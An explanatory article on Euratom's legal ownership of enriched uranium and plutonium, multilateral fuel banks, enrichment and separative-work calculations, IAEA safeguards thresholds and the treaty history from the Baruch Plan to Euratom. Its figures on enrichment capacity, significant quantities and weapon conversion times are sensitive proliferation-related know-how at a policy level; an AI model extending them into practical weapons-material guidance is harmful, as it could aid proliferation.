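# Euratom ownership of fissile material and multilateral nuclear fuel banks

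## Why enriched uranium and plutonium can be controlled

The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) is an organisation of European states established in 1958. Under its founding treaty, it legally owns the enriched uranium and plutonium in its members' civil nuclear programmes, but the power companies and laboratories that hold the material have an unlimited right to use it. A nuclear fuel bank holds uranium enriched for use in reactors, which a state can buy if its usual suppliers cut it off. Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, have set aside such stocks since 2010 in the hope that states with a guaranteed source of fuel will not build their own enrichment plants.

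Both schemes depend on the fact that a nuclear weapon needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Neither can be mined, and each is made in a specialised kind of plant. Governments can weigh the material, seal it, recount it and hold legal title to it. They have much less control over the knowledge of how to make it. The US Institute for Energy and Environmental Research (IEER 2005) thought that with enrichment techniques "the horse has already left the barn" in many ways.

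### The fuel chain

Natural uranium is a mixture of two isotopes, variants of the same element that differ only in their number of neutrons. About 99.3% is uranium-238 and 0.7% is uranium-235. The physicist John Holdren explains in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026) that a uranium-235 nucleus splits readily when a neutron strikes it, releasing two or three more neutrons and a great deal of energy. If the concentration of uranium-235 is high enough, those neutrons split further nuclei and the reaction sustains itself. Uranium-238 cannot sustain a chain reaction on its own.

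Most power reactors need fuel with roughly 3% to 5% uranium-235, while weapons typically use about 90%. The IAEA classifies uranium below 20% as low-enriched uranium (LEU) and uranium at 20% or above as highly enriched uranium (HEU).

Fuel for an ordinary reactor starts at a mine, which ships uranium oxide. A conversion plant turns the oxide into uranium hexafluoride because, as the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* notes, enrichment processes need uranium as a gas at a fairly low temperature. An enrichment plant then raises the share of uranium-235. Today it almost always uses centrifuges, tall cylinders spinning at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more, which push the slightly heavier molecules containing uranium-238 outwards. One centrifuge does very little enrichment, so operators connect hundreds or thousands of them in cascades. A fabrication plant then makes the enriched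 uranium into fuel assemblies for the reactor.

Inside the reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239. Part of this plutonium splits and adds to the reactor's output. The rest remains in the spent fuel, mixed with unused uranium and intensely radioactive waste. A reprocessing plant can separate the plutonium, which can then be used in new reactor fuel or in a weapon.

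Enrichment and reprocessing are the two steps that matter for weapons. Uranium ore, uranium hexafluoride and fresh LEU fuel cannot be used in a bomb without further enrichment, nor can the plutonium in spent fuel until it is extracted. The Canadian-designed Candu reactor still produces plutonium even though it runs on natural uranium, which needs no enrichment. Holdren considers reprocessing more demanding, more dangerous and harder to conceal than enrichment, so enrichment is the harder of the two to police. The machines alone also do not show what their owner intends. According to the Federation of American Scientists' explainer *Gas Centrifuge Technology*, a cascade for reactor fuel differs from one for weapons in how the operator connects the centrifuges.

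### How much work enrichment takes

An enrichment plant takes in feed (mass F) and puts out product (P) and depleted waste, known as tails (W). No uranium disappears on the way, and neither does any uranium-235. With x for the fraction of uranium-235 in each stream, this gives two equations:

$$F = P + W \qquad F x_F = P x_P + W x_W$$

Solving them for the feed gives

$$\frac{F}{P} = \frac{x_P - x_W}{x_F - x_W}$$

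The effort involved is a separate quantity. FAS's *Separation Theory* traces the standard measure to the physicist Paul Dirac, who in 1941 assigned a "value" to a gas according to how thoroughly someone has sorted its isotopes. The value function is

$$V(x) = (2x - 1)\,\ln\frac{x}{1 - x}$$

It is zero for an even mixture and rises towards either extreme, so that well-stripped tails count as an achievement just as rich product does. Separative work is the value of what leaves the plant minus the value of what entered:

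$$S = P\,V(x_P) + W\,V(x_W) - F\,V(x_F)$$

Companies sell enrichment in separative work units (SWU), each equal to one kilogram of separative work. MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001) explains that the formula for separative work (S) is commercially useful because, in an ideal cascade, S is proportional to the total flow of material, and so to the energy and capital required.

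Making a kilogram of reactor fuel enriched to 4.05% from natural uranium at 0.711%, with tails of 0.20%, takes (4.05 − 0.20) / (0.711 − 0.20), or about 7.5 kg, of feed. This leaves 6.5 kg of tails. The three values are V(0.0405) = 2.91, V(0.002) = 6.19 and V(0.00711) = 4.87. With unrounded numbers, the formula gives about 6.7 SWU.

Real deliveries are close to the calculated figures. The Euratom Supply Agency, the Euratom body that concludes supply contracts, publishes totals for the European Union's power companies. In 2025 they received 1,863 tonnes of enriched uranium, made from 14,139 tonnes of feed with 12,130 tonnes of separative work. (Plants inside the EU did 73% of that work and Russian plants 23%.) Each kilogram of product therefore took 7.59 kg of feed and 6.51 SWU, which are within about 1% and 2% of the calculated values. The 4.05% enrichment and 0.20% tails assay used in the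 calculation are rounded averages over many contracts, and a true tails assay slightly above 0.20% would account for most of the gap.

Buyers have some choice over how much uranium-235 to leave in the tails. At 0.30%, the same kilogram of fuel needs 9.1 kg of uranium but only 5.4 SWU. More enrichment can therefore replace some mining, so a supplier with spare centrifuges can help buyers when uranium is short.

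The formula also shows why civil enrichment plants worry people. In Holdren's example, a large reactor of 1,000 megawatts uses about 20,000 kg of fuel enriched to 5% each year. Enriching that fuel takes about 146,000 SWU, the annual output of about 2,900 modern centrifuges. Holdren estimates that the same centrifuges could enrich enough uranium for roughly 15 to 30 weapons a year. IEER's estimate is similar per reactor. It found that 1% of the capacity needed to fuel a thousand reactors, or enough for ten, could yield material for at least 175 weapons a year. These figures cover only enrichment capacity, and a state would still have to reconfigure the plant and then design and build the weapons.

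An enrichment plant that is too small to be much use to a power industry can still be large enough for a weapons programme. Holdren puts Iran's capacity before the American strikes of June 2025 at 60,000 to 100,000 SWU a year, which is less than its single power reactor needs but enough in theory for several weapons annually. Enriching uranium to 5% also takes about 70% of the work needed to reach weapons grade, so a stock of LEU is a head start, but only for someone who has centrifuges. This is the technical case for supplying states with fuel instead of enrichment plants.

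### Safeguards

Safeguards are the accounting, inspection and reporting that the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material has stayed in its declared use. The balance equations above make the accounting possible. The uranium in an operator's declared product and tails must add up to the uranium in the declared feed, and inspectors can measure whether it does.

Inspection needs a threshold because no measurement is perfect. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary sets it at the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. This is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of contained uranium-235 for HEU and 75 kg of contained uranium-235 for LEU. The agency also estimates how long a state that had prepared everything else would need to turn each material into weapon components, and inspectors need to visit most often where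 that time is shortest. The estimates are seven to ten days for plutonium or HEU metal, one to three weeks for pure compounds and fresh fuel containing plutonium, one to three months for spent fuel, and three to twelve months for LEU.

The IAEA's significant quantity is a planning figure that includes an allowance for manufacturing losses. Commentators often describe it as the minimum for a bomb, but George Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, says this is a mistake. The US Department of Energy uses a different figure for plutonium, 4 kg. Moore estimates that the IAEA would have to inspect about twice as often if it adopted that number. The agency is already short of money, so the thresholds are partly a budget decision.

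The enriched uranium that EU companies received in 2025 contained about 75 tonnes of uranium-235, or roughly 1,000 significant quantities. The mixed uranium-plutonium fuel loaded into French and Dutch reactors that year contained 8,200 kg of plutonium, which is also about 1,000 significant quantities. But the two materials belong in different categories of danger, because the IAEA allows months for the enriched uranium and weeks for the mixed fuel.

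Safeguards deter states through the risk of early detection but do not physically stop them, and the IAEA promises credible rather than absolute assurance. Some uranium always clings to pipes and filters, where it is hard to measure. Large plants are especially hard to safeguard. In *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, Goldston, Walker and Glaser considered a commercial plant whose operator reconfigured one-eighth of its capacity. On their assumptions, that part alone could produce 17 significant quantities a month, which gives inspectors very little time. Undeclared sites are another problem. After inspectors discovered hidden material and activities in some states, the IAEA spent the 1990s extending its methods beyond checking declarations to looking for what states had left out. In 1997 it adopted a model "additional protocol", which gives it more information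 and access in states that accept it.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's bargain

Most states accept these inspections because of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 5 March 1970. Five of its parties, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, are nuclear-weapon states because they exploded a device before 1967. All the others promise under Article II not to make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and under Article III to accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Article III also requires every party to export such material, and the equipment for making it, to non-nuclear-weapon states only under safeguards.

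Article IV is what the others get in return. It preserves their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear research and to the peaceful "production and use" of nuclear energy. All parties have this right equally, but they must exercise it "in conformity with" Articles I and II. Article IV also commits them to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. (The weapon states also promise, in Article VI, to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.)

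Article IV of the NPT does not mention enrichment or reprocessing, so whether it includes a right to enrich depends on how it is read. On the broad reading, "production and use" plainly covers making one's own fuel, provided the state accepts safeguards. James Goodby, a former American diplomat, describes states that reject any two-tier system for enrichment and reprocessing plants and believe they have every right to develop all of a civil nuclear programme. On the narrow reading, the right is to nuclear energy and not to any particular technology, and the words "in conformity with" make it conditional, so a state whose enrichment has no believable civil purpose cannot invoke it. The broad reading fits practice better, since Japan and Brazil, both non-weapon states, enrich uranium under safeguards and other parties do not treat this as a breach. But the condition is also in the text, and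 the NPT has no agreed procedure for deciding when a state has failed to meet it.

States still disagree about how far a country may enrich uranium. In early December 2026, the United States and Iran were at war, and Washington was demanding that Iran give up enrichment altogether. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed that the United States accept Iran's right to civilian enrichment in return for the reopening of the Strait of Hormuz, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Guterres says Iran-US war can end if Hormuz reopens*. He put the limit for NPT members at "three point something percent". Iran's mission in Vienna objected that no binding instrument contains a 3% ceiling, according to *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment* (2026) from PressTV, the Iranian state broadcaster. The mission cited 20% uranium for medical isotopes, and higher levels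 for naval propulsion, as lawful peaceful uses.

Iran is correct that the NPT sets no percentage limit on enrichment. Grenada Chronicle's *Iran refutes UN chief’s claim that NPT caps enrichment* (2026), a reprint from Al Jazeera, suggests that Guterres had in mind the 3.67% cap in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, from which the United States withdrew in 2018. Even the naval example has some basis, since the IAEA's standard agreement lets a state, by arrangement with the agency, take material out of safeguards for non-explosive military uses such as submarine fuel.

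The dispute limits what designers of a fuel bank can ask of states. Requiring states to renounce enrichment would raise objections under Article IV, and a scheme that leaves that right intact can only make enrichment less attractive.

### Two tests and three instruments

The NPT's bargain supplies two tests for any arrangement of this kind. The first is whether the hazard was confined, meaning that weapon-usable material stayed in its declared peaceful use and that enrichment and reprocessing did not spread to many more states. The second is whether members could still get reactor fuel when they needed it, including when a supplier had political reasons to refuse.

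A system of control has to keep material out of weapons while giving its members a reliable supply of fuel. Doing both is harder than simply locking up all the material or selling centrifuges to anyone who wants them. The two goals are also linked. The National Academies' *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* points out that a country that builds its own enrichment or reprocessing plant to secure its fuel also acquires the means to make weapons material. A supply system that members do not trust will therefore eventually fail to prevent proliferation as well.

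Governments have tried three instruments, which are easy to run together because Euratom combines two of them:

- **Owning the material.** A common body holds legal title, whoever has physical possession. Title settles whose material it is, but it does not by itself move a gram or keep a door locked.
- **Controlling its supply.** A common body decides who may buy from whom, typically by having to sign the contract. This works before the material arrives, and it can operate without any common ownership.
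- **Guaranteeing its supply.** A common body promises fuel to states that have lost their normal source. It takes nothing away from anyone, so its effect on the hazard depends entirely on whether states believe the promise and change their plans because of it.

Euratom relies on owning fissile material and controlling its supply, backed by its own inspectors. The fuel banks guarantee supply and require IAEA safeguards on whatever they deliver.

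## 1945 to 1957: From the Baruch Plan to the bargain over Euratom

The first serious plan for international ownership of fissile material appeared within a year of Hiroshima, and it went much further than anything governments have set up since. In January 1946 the US State Department asked five consultants how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public dam-building and power agency, chaired the group. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory, was the only physicist, and the others were company executives. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) took about seven weeks to write. It went to a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, so historians call it the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

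### Why the consultants rejected inspection alone

The group unanimously rejected the idea it had started with, which most people held at the time, that nations would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check. Peaceful and military work share most of the same steps, so an inspector at a lawful national plant would have to find out what its operators intended to do with the product. Barnard and colleagues cited an estimate that a single plant using gaseous diffusion, the main enrichment technology of the 1940s, would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check individual people as well as meters and accounts. They doubted that good scientists would take such a job. They also thought that inspectors who did no research of their own would fall behind and be unable to search for factories that used principles they had never heard of.

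Their deeper objection was political. If every nation could run its own plants, each would suspect the others of cheating, and that suspicion would give it a reason to cheat too.

They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would do the dangerous work itself. It would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and build and operate the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium. It would keep ownership of everything it produced. It would also conduct the research on atomic explosives, so that nobody else knew more about them than it did. Nations and companies could have research reactors and, in time, power reactors, but only under licence and with leased fuel. That fuel would be "denatured", meaning diluted with other isotopes to make it harder to use in a bomb.

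These rules would have made violations easier to detect. Under them, the consultants wrote, "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal", so a uranium mine or enrichment plant owned by anyone else would be a danger signal whatever its stated purpose. This is a strong argument, and the dispute over Iran's enrichment shows the drawback of not adopting the rule, because under the NPT governments have to argue about what a declared plant is for.

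But international ownership would have given other countries warning of a seizure without physically preventing one. The authority's plants would still have stood on some nation's soil, and that nation could have seized them. The consultants wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among countries so that none would gain much by seizing those on its territory. They also relied on uranium being the only practical starting material and on its known deposits being few. The first assumption has held up much better than the second, because prospectors soon found much more uranium.

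### Baruch's version and the Soviet refusal

The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American proposal to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) kept the authority but called for "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities, which left more room for national property. Baruch's main addition was a set of penalties, fixed in advance and not subject to any state's veto, for offences such as seizing one of the authority's plants, which he thought could give a country a bomb within 12 months. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes that this went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the whole system was working.

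Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union five days later with the opposite sequence. All states would first sign a convention banning atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and they would discuss controls only after that. In his 1997 history of the IAEA, former agency official David Fischer judged that Stalin would never have accepted such a large transfer of power to an international body, especially one that the West would probably lead. Moscow especially objected to losing the veto.

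The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes documents from Stalin's files which suggest that the Soviet leadership cared a good deal about how its refusal looked. Foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov publicly condemned the plan as a device for preserving the American monopoly. In October 1946 a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet delegation seemed to oppose verification altogether, and the next month Stalin approved a call for permanent inspection bodies. In August 1945 he had started a crash programme to build a bomb. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given it up.

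Better drafting would probably not have saved the plan. The Soviet complaint still had substance, whatever Stalin's motives. Baruch wanted Moscow to open its mines and hand over its plants while the United States kept its bombs. Gromyko wanted the United States to disarm on trust while it was rapidly demobilising its conventional forces in Europe. Neither government had a reason to go first. On 31 December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council blocked any further step. OSTI's *international control*, a US government history page, calls the plan "a dead letter" by early 1947.

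In June 1947 the Soviet Union proposed that nations keep their own nuclear programmes and submit to reporting and inspection, but the United States rejected this as inadequate. Fischer compares the proposal to the system the NPT introduced some twenty years later, except that the proposal would also have covered the United States and the Soviet Union. States eventually adopted a system much like the one Lilienthal's group had examined and dismissed.

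The United States meanwhile tried to keep the technology and the uranium to itself. The McMahon Act of 1946 barred the exchange of information on industrial uses of atomic energy until effective safeguards existed. Together with Britain and Canada, the United States also formed a purchasing agency that for several years bought almost all the uranium mined outside the Soviet bloc. This control of supply did not prevent the first Soviet test in August 1949, which came far sooner than many American officials had expected. The buyers' arrangement broke down in 1963, when South Africa sold uranium to France without safeguards.

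### Atoms for Peace and the IAEA as a bank

President Dwight Eisenhower tried a more modest form of pooling, which would not require any country to surrender its mines or plants. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, he proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their fissile material to a new international agency, which would distribute it for peaceful use. Fischer, in *Looking back* (1987), says the chief purpose was disarmament, because contributions would reduce American and Soviet stocks until neither side had enough for a surprise knockout blow.

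Molotov objected that the scheme would spread stockpiles of weapon-grade material around the world. The American diplomat Gerard Smith later recalled having to explain to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that Molotov was better informed on the technical point. When the Soviets asked how the United States would prevent this, the Americans could answer only that "ways could be found".

With Moscow refusing to take part, Washington suggested in November 1954 that the agency might act as a clearing house for requests and hold no material itself. After the Soviet Union joined the talks in July 1955, Washington moved partway back to the idea of a bank. The IAEA's Statute, which 81 countries approved in October 1956, has traces of both ideas. Article III authorises the agency to provide materials, services and equipment. According to Fischer, Articles IX and XII.B reflect the concept of a bank,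 and the Statute lets the IAEA set up stores of fissile material and recruit guards for them. The negotiators imagined something like a trading company that would buy and resell fuel and even whole plants. But they did not require any member to buy or sell through it, so governments would use the bank only if they preferred it to dealing with each other directly.

Countries exchanged nuclear technology for oversight mostly through bilateral deals rather than an international pool, for several reasons. Many members of the US Congress wanted to choose who received American material and to apply American safeguards to it, and they did not want it to reach the Soviet Union or its allies through a pool. The IAEA had no safeguards system of its own in its first years. Demand was also weak, since competitive nuclear power was much further off than Eisenhower had supposed, and by 1957 there was a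 glut of nuclear material. The United States had signed co-operation agreements with 42 countries by the end of 1959, and the Soviet Union had signed 26 by 1968. *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, by Hatz, considers the exchange of technology for oversight as a possible model for AI.

The deposits were also far too small to disarm anyone. The United States pledged 5,000 kg of uranium-235 and promised to match whatever others gave. Britain pledged 20 kg, and the Soviet Union pledged 50 kg in low-enriched form, which is less than one "significant quantity" as the IAEA now defines it. During Eisenhower's presidency, the American arsenal grew from about 1,200 warheads to 18,700.

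### What France, Germany and the United States wanted from Euratom

The next opportunity for common ownership came in Western Europe. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg already ran their coal and steel industries under a joint authority. Jean Monnet, who had been its president, wanted another industry to integrate, and in January 1955 a lawyer at the US Atomic Energy Commission suggested nuclear power. Mervyn O'Driscoll's *The European Parliament and the Euratom Treaty* (2002) describes Monnet's belief, badly mistaken at least about France, that the field had no established national interests.

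The foreign ministers agreed at Messina in June 1955 to explore the idea. A group of experts under Louis Armand, the head of the French railways, then recommended that a Community agency should have the right to buy and own all fissile resources and should control their supply. This amounted to a monopoly, but the experts kept that word out of their final report.

French delegates publicly defended the monopoly as the best guarantee of equal access for all and of effective control over use, according to *Euratom's monopoly over the supply of fissile materials*, a summary by CVCE, an archive of European integration. They warned that without such control the Americans would refuse to co-operate or would impose controls of their own. CVCE considers that France's real concerns were to stop Germany from developing an independent atomic industry and to get enough cheap material for French plants.

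France did need the material, because it had a larger nuclear programme than its five partners combined but no enrichment plant. The United States would not share enrichment technology, and in February 1955 Britain declined to build a plant in France. O'Driscoll adds that France, as the largest user, expected to gain most from any favourable American treatment of Euratom. The public and private motives were compatible, since a control system strict enough to reassure Washington would also restrain German industry.

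West Germany's economics minister, Ludwig Erhard, disliked central planning and feared another body like the coal and steel authority. Franz Josef Strauss, the atomic affairs minister, called community ownership "socialistic". German chemical and electrical companies hoped to do better by dealing directly with the Americans and the British. The Germans' stronger objection was that common ownership would be unequal. It would bind Germany more tightly than France, which insisted on keeping its military material outside Euratom's control.

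American policy did much to decide the matter. On 22 February 1956 Eisenhower offered 20,000 kg of enriched uranium for peaceful uses in friendly countries, with better terms for a community than for a single state. In May his government told the six that it would deal directly with a joint organisation only if that organisation had effective authority, including complete control and ownership of nuclear fuel. Eisenhower and Dulles also pressed the US Atomic Energy Commission to hold back or amend bilateral deals with individual members, which weakened the German companies' best alternative to Euratom. When Strauss repeated that the plan was socialistic, the American ambassador pointed out that the United States kept its own fissile material under the same kind of government monopoly.

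Germany also had a non-nuclear reason to give way. Its government wanted a general common market, France was more interested in Euratom, and the negotiators had tied the two treaties together. In January 1956 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer ordered his ministers to support integration. The Suez crisis that autumn made French leaders more eager for a European partnership and an alternative to Middle Eastern oil.

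### How the negotiators split ownership from use

Strauss was still calling exclusive Euratom ownership "radically unacceptable" in October 1956. At a meeting of the heads of delegation on 13 and 14 December, France asked for a guaranteed preferential supply of fissile materials for ten years, enough to cover its existing programme. The request was awkward because France had been defending the monopoly in the name of equal access, and its partners objected, Germany most strongly.

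The French delegation answered that Euratom's ownership and monopoly were fundamental and not negotiable. To end the deadlock, however, it accepted three exceptions. According to CVCE, a member state could buy from a country outside the Community if Euratom's supplies were too small, too expensive or on terms different from those on the world market. These were large concessions, because member states would have to buy from Euratom only as long as it supplied them about as well as the market would.

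The exceptions dealt with supply and left open who would own the material. The secretariat of the conference's Euratom group was still working on that question when it wrote its *Memorandum on the ownership of fissile material in Euratom* (1957), dated 1 February. The heads of government and foreign ministers settled it in Paris on 19 and 20 February. Euratom would own only "special" fissile materials, meaning plutonium-239, uranium-233 and enriched uranium, and not ores or natural uranium. Common ownership would therefore begin much later in the fuel chain than the American planners of 1946 had wanted, when the material was closer to being usable in a weapon.

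The German foreign minister, Heinrich von Brentano, had suggested to his French counterpart, Christian Pineau, that the treaty separate ownership from possession. Euratom's formal title and the holders' unlimited right of use come from this suggestion. France could say it had won the principle of common ownership, while German companies kept nearly everything that makes ownership commercially valuable. The six signed the treaty in Rome on 25 March 1957.

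O'Driscoll concludes that the bargaining had effectively "gutted" Euratom, which is fair if the standard is Armand's plan or an integrated European nuclear industry. As a means of confining the hazard, the settlement was weaker than the 1946 design because ownership no longer helped detection. The authority proposed in 1946 would have run every dangerous plant as well as owning the material, so any plant it did not run would have been a warning. Euratom's members kept their plants in national and private hands, so a plant outside Euratom's control was not in itself suspicious, and detection would depend mostly on inspectors. Euratom's ownership of the fuel was more useful in dealing with the United States, which had asked for a single body that owned the fuel and could answer for it.

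## The 1957 Treaty: ownership, supply and inspection

The Euratom Treaty came into force on 1 January 1958, and three of its chapters govern nuclear material. Chapter 8 (Articles 86 to 91) gives the Community ownership of special fissile material. Chapter 6 (Articles 52 to 76) sets up the Supply Agency and puts it between buyers and sellers. Chapter 7 (Articles 77 to 85) makes the European Commission, the Community's executive, responsible for inspection.

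The chapters depend on each other. The Community owns only material that is subject to its safeguards, companies may use that material only if they follow the inspection and supply rules, and the Commission's inspectors check compliance with both. The supply and inspection rules start with ore, but ownership starts only with enriched uranium and plutonium. Most of the uranium that European power companies buy ends up as depleted tails, so it never becomes Community property.

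### What the Community owns

Under Article 86, the Community owns any enriched uranium or plutonium that a member state, company or person produces or imports. Material set aside for defence is exempt from safeguards and therefore from Community ownership. Article 87 gives anyone who has properly come into possession of the Community's material an "unlimited right of use and consumption", subject to safeguards, health and safety rules and the Supply Agency's right of option. A power company can therefore use the Community's uranium in its reactor without paying rent. National law governs the ownership of everything else, including natural and depleted uranium.

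The treaty also prevents the Community from making or losing money on its property. The Supply Agency has to keep a Special Fissile Materials Financial Account, which works roughly as follows. If a company imports enriched uranium worth €30 million, the Agency credits the company with €30 million because the Community has acquired the title, and debits it the same amount because the company keeps the uranium. The entries cancel out, so no money moves. If the uranium's value later falls to €20 million, the company bears the €10 million loss, and if the value rises, the company keeps the gain. A holder that hands material back to the Community is credited with its value, so the Community would in effect have to pay to take possession of material it already owned.

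Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a legal officer at the Commission, describes this ownership as nominal in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026), which seems about right. An owner can normally use a thing, profit from it and decide who gets it next. Here the holder can use the material and profit from it. The Community has a say in who gets it next, but that power comes from the supply chapter and applies equally to natural uranium, which the Community does not own. The Commission's power to withdraw material from an operator that breaks the inspection rules does not depend on ownership either, because it also covers both natural and enriched uranium.

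Ownership still matters if someone acquires material improperly. The right of use extends only to material that has "properly" come into a holder's possession, so a thief or smuggler could not invoke it against the Community. Ownership also strengthens the Community's claim to take part when governments negotiate about nuclear material. The Court of Justice reasoned in 1978 that any loss or misuse of the material necessarily concerns the Community, because the material is its property. The Community still needs inspectors to detect missing material.

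### How the supply rules work

Article 52 bases supply on equal access and bans any practice designed to give particular users a privileged position. France had requested the opposite in December 1956, ten years of preferential supply. The Supply Agency may not discriminate between buyers based on their intended use of the material, unless that use is unlawful or breaks a condition set by a foreign supplier. A foreign government that sells material on the condition that it is used peacefully can therefore rely on the Agency to refuse other uses.

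The Agency has two main powers. Its right of option means that producers in the Community must offer it their ores, natural uranium and special fissile material before they use, transfer or store them. It also has the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts for material from inside or outside the Community. A contract not submitted to the Agency for conclusion is not valid in Community law (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *EURATOM*, 2015). The Commission appoints the Agency's head, can give it directives and can veto its decisions. A company that objects to the Agency's use of either power can take the matter to the Commission, which has one month to decide.

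The negotiators designed the Agency as a clearing house. Under Article 60, users regularly tell it how much material they need, in what form, from where, for what purpose, when and at what price. Producers tell it what they can offer. The Agency informs all users of the offers and total demand, and asks them to place orders by a deadline. Prices are supposed to result from balancing these orders against supply. Contracts with producers may not run for more than ten years unless the Commission agrees.

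If there is not enough material, the Agency shares out each offer in proportion to the orders for it. Suppose a mine offers 900 tonnes of uranium and three companies order 600, 400 and 200 tonnes. The orders total 1,200 tonnes, so each company gets three-quarters of its order, or 450, 300 and 150 tonnes. This prevents a large company from buying up the whole offer and a government from directing its country's uranium to its own industry first. However, a company that expects a shortage has a reason to order more than it needs.

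Article 61 requires the Agency to meet all orders unless "legal or material obstacles" prevent it. In practice, this stops the Agency from refusing a customer it dislikes, but it does not guarantee fuel, because a lack of uranium is itself a material obstacle. The treaty does not require anyone to keep a reserve. Article 72 allows the Agency to build up commercial stocks and the Commission to set up emergency stocks, but the member governments, meeting in the Council, must approve the funding for the emergency stocks.

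Article 66 lets users buy directly from outside the Community if the Commission finds, on their application, that the Agency cannot deliver within a reasonable time or can do so only at excessive prices. This preserves the exceptions for scarcity and high prices that France accepted at the end of 1956. The permission lasts a year, but the Commission can extend it. The Commission also has a month to object to each contract. A power company cannot decide for itself that the Agency has failed, so it would have to notice a shortage early to benefit from Article 66.

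The export rules are strictest for material that could be used in a weapon. Producers may sell ore and natural uranium abroad if the Agency does not want them and the Commission authorises the sale, on terms no better than those they offered the Agency. Only the Agency may export special fissile material, and it also needs the Commission's authorisation. Article 62 is much less strict within the Community. It leaves plutonium and enriched uranium with their producers, who may use them for their own needs, store them with the Agency's authorisation or, in some cases, transfer them to a connected company.

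Article 75 exempts a large part of the industry from these supply rules. If a company sends uranium away for conversion, enrichment or fuel fabrication and gets it back, the supply chapter does not apply, and the company only has to notify the Agency. The Euratom Supply Agency (2025) says it concludes contracts for nuclear materials but only "acknowledges" contracts for services, so it must sign a contract to supply natural uranium but not one to enrich it. This arrangement makes sense for sharing out scarce uranium, but it would be an odd way to confine the hazard by itself, and it leaves most of that work to the inspectors.

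### What the inspectors check

Article 77 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) requires the Commission to satisfy itself that users do not divert material from the uses they have declared, and that everyone respects the supply rules and any promises Euratom has made to foreign suppliers. The chapter does not ban nuclear weapons, and Article 84 exempts material that a member is processing for defence or has placed in a military establishment.

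Anyone who sets up or runs a nuclear plant must tell the Commission the plant's basic technical characteristics and keep records that account for all the material. The Commission must also approve the techniques used in reprocessing. *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards*, which replaced a 2005 regulation and entered into force on 6 July 2025, sets out the details. An operator must send a preliminary description of the plant once it has settled the main design options, and a complete one at least 200 days before the first nuclear material arrives. From then on it must report every change in its stock, usually each month. The Lithuanian nuclear regulator VATESI notes that most of the old reporting forms stay in use until 16 October 2028.

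Nuclear material accounting resembles a shop's stocktaking. If a plant starts with 100 tonnes of uranium, receives 20 and ships 15, its book inventory is 105 tonnes. If the next physical count finds 104.98 tonnes, the plant has 20 kg of "material unaccounted for". Measurement error may explain the gap, so operators must also record estimates of that error.

How strictly the rules apply depends partly on a unit called the effective kilogram. For enriched uranium, this is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment:

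$$E = m x^2$$

A tonne of uranium enriched to 4% counts as 1.6 effective kilograms, and a tonne enriched to 90% counts as 810. Sites that hold one effective kilogram or less, such as small laboratories, face lighter requirements.

Article 81 gives inspectors access "at all times" to all the places, data and people they need. The Commission consults a member state only before an inspector's first assignment there, and does not need permission for later visits. National officials may accompany the inspector but may not cause delay. If someone refuses entry, the President of the Court of Justice rules within three days on whether to compel the inspection. In an emergency, the Commission can order an inspection and seek the Court's approval afterwards.

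Euratom's 161 inspectors carried out 1,234 inspections in 2014 (Södersten, 2019, *The Changing Landscape of Non-proliferation and the EU*). Operators know about most inspections in advance, but 82 in 2020 and 62 in 2021 came unannounced or with no more than 48 hours' notice, according to Mildenstein's article for the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency. Euratom's methods are best at finding discrepancies in declared material. It does not routinely use techniques for finding undeclared plants, such as testing the surroundings for traces of radioactivity.

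Article 80 also lets the Commission require operators to deposit surplus plutonium or enriched uranium with the Agency or in another store that the Commission can supervise. This is the closest the treaty comes to the pooling that American planners had wanted in 1946, but Södersten reports that the Commission does not apply it. Applying it would probably not have changed much, because operators could have the material back at once on request.

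### What happens when an operator breaks the rules

The Commission can sanction a company directly under Article 83, which lists four sanctions in order of severity: a warning, the loss of special benefits such as financial help, up to four months under outside administration, and the withdrawal of some or all of the company's nuclear material. If a member state is at fault, the Commission can set it a deadline and then take it to the Court of Justice without the preliminary exchanges that EU law normally requires.

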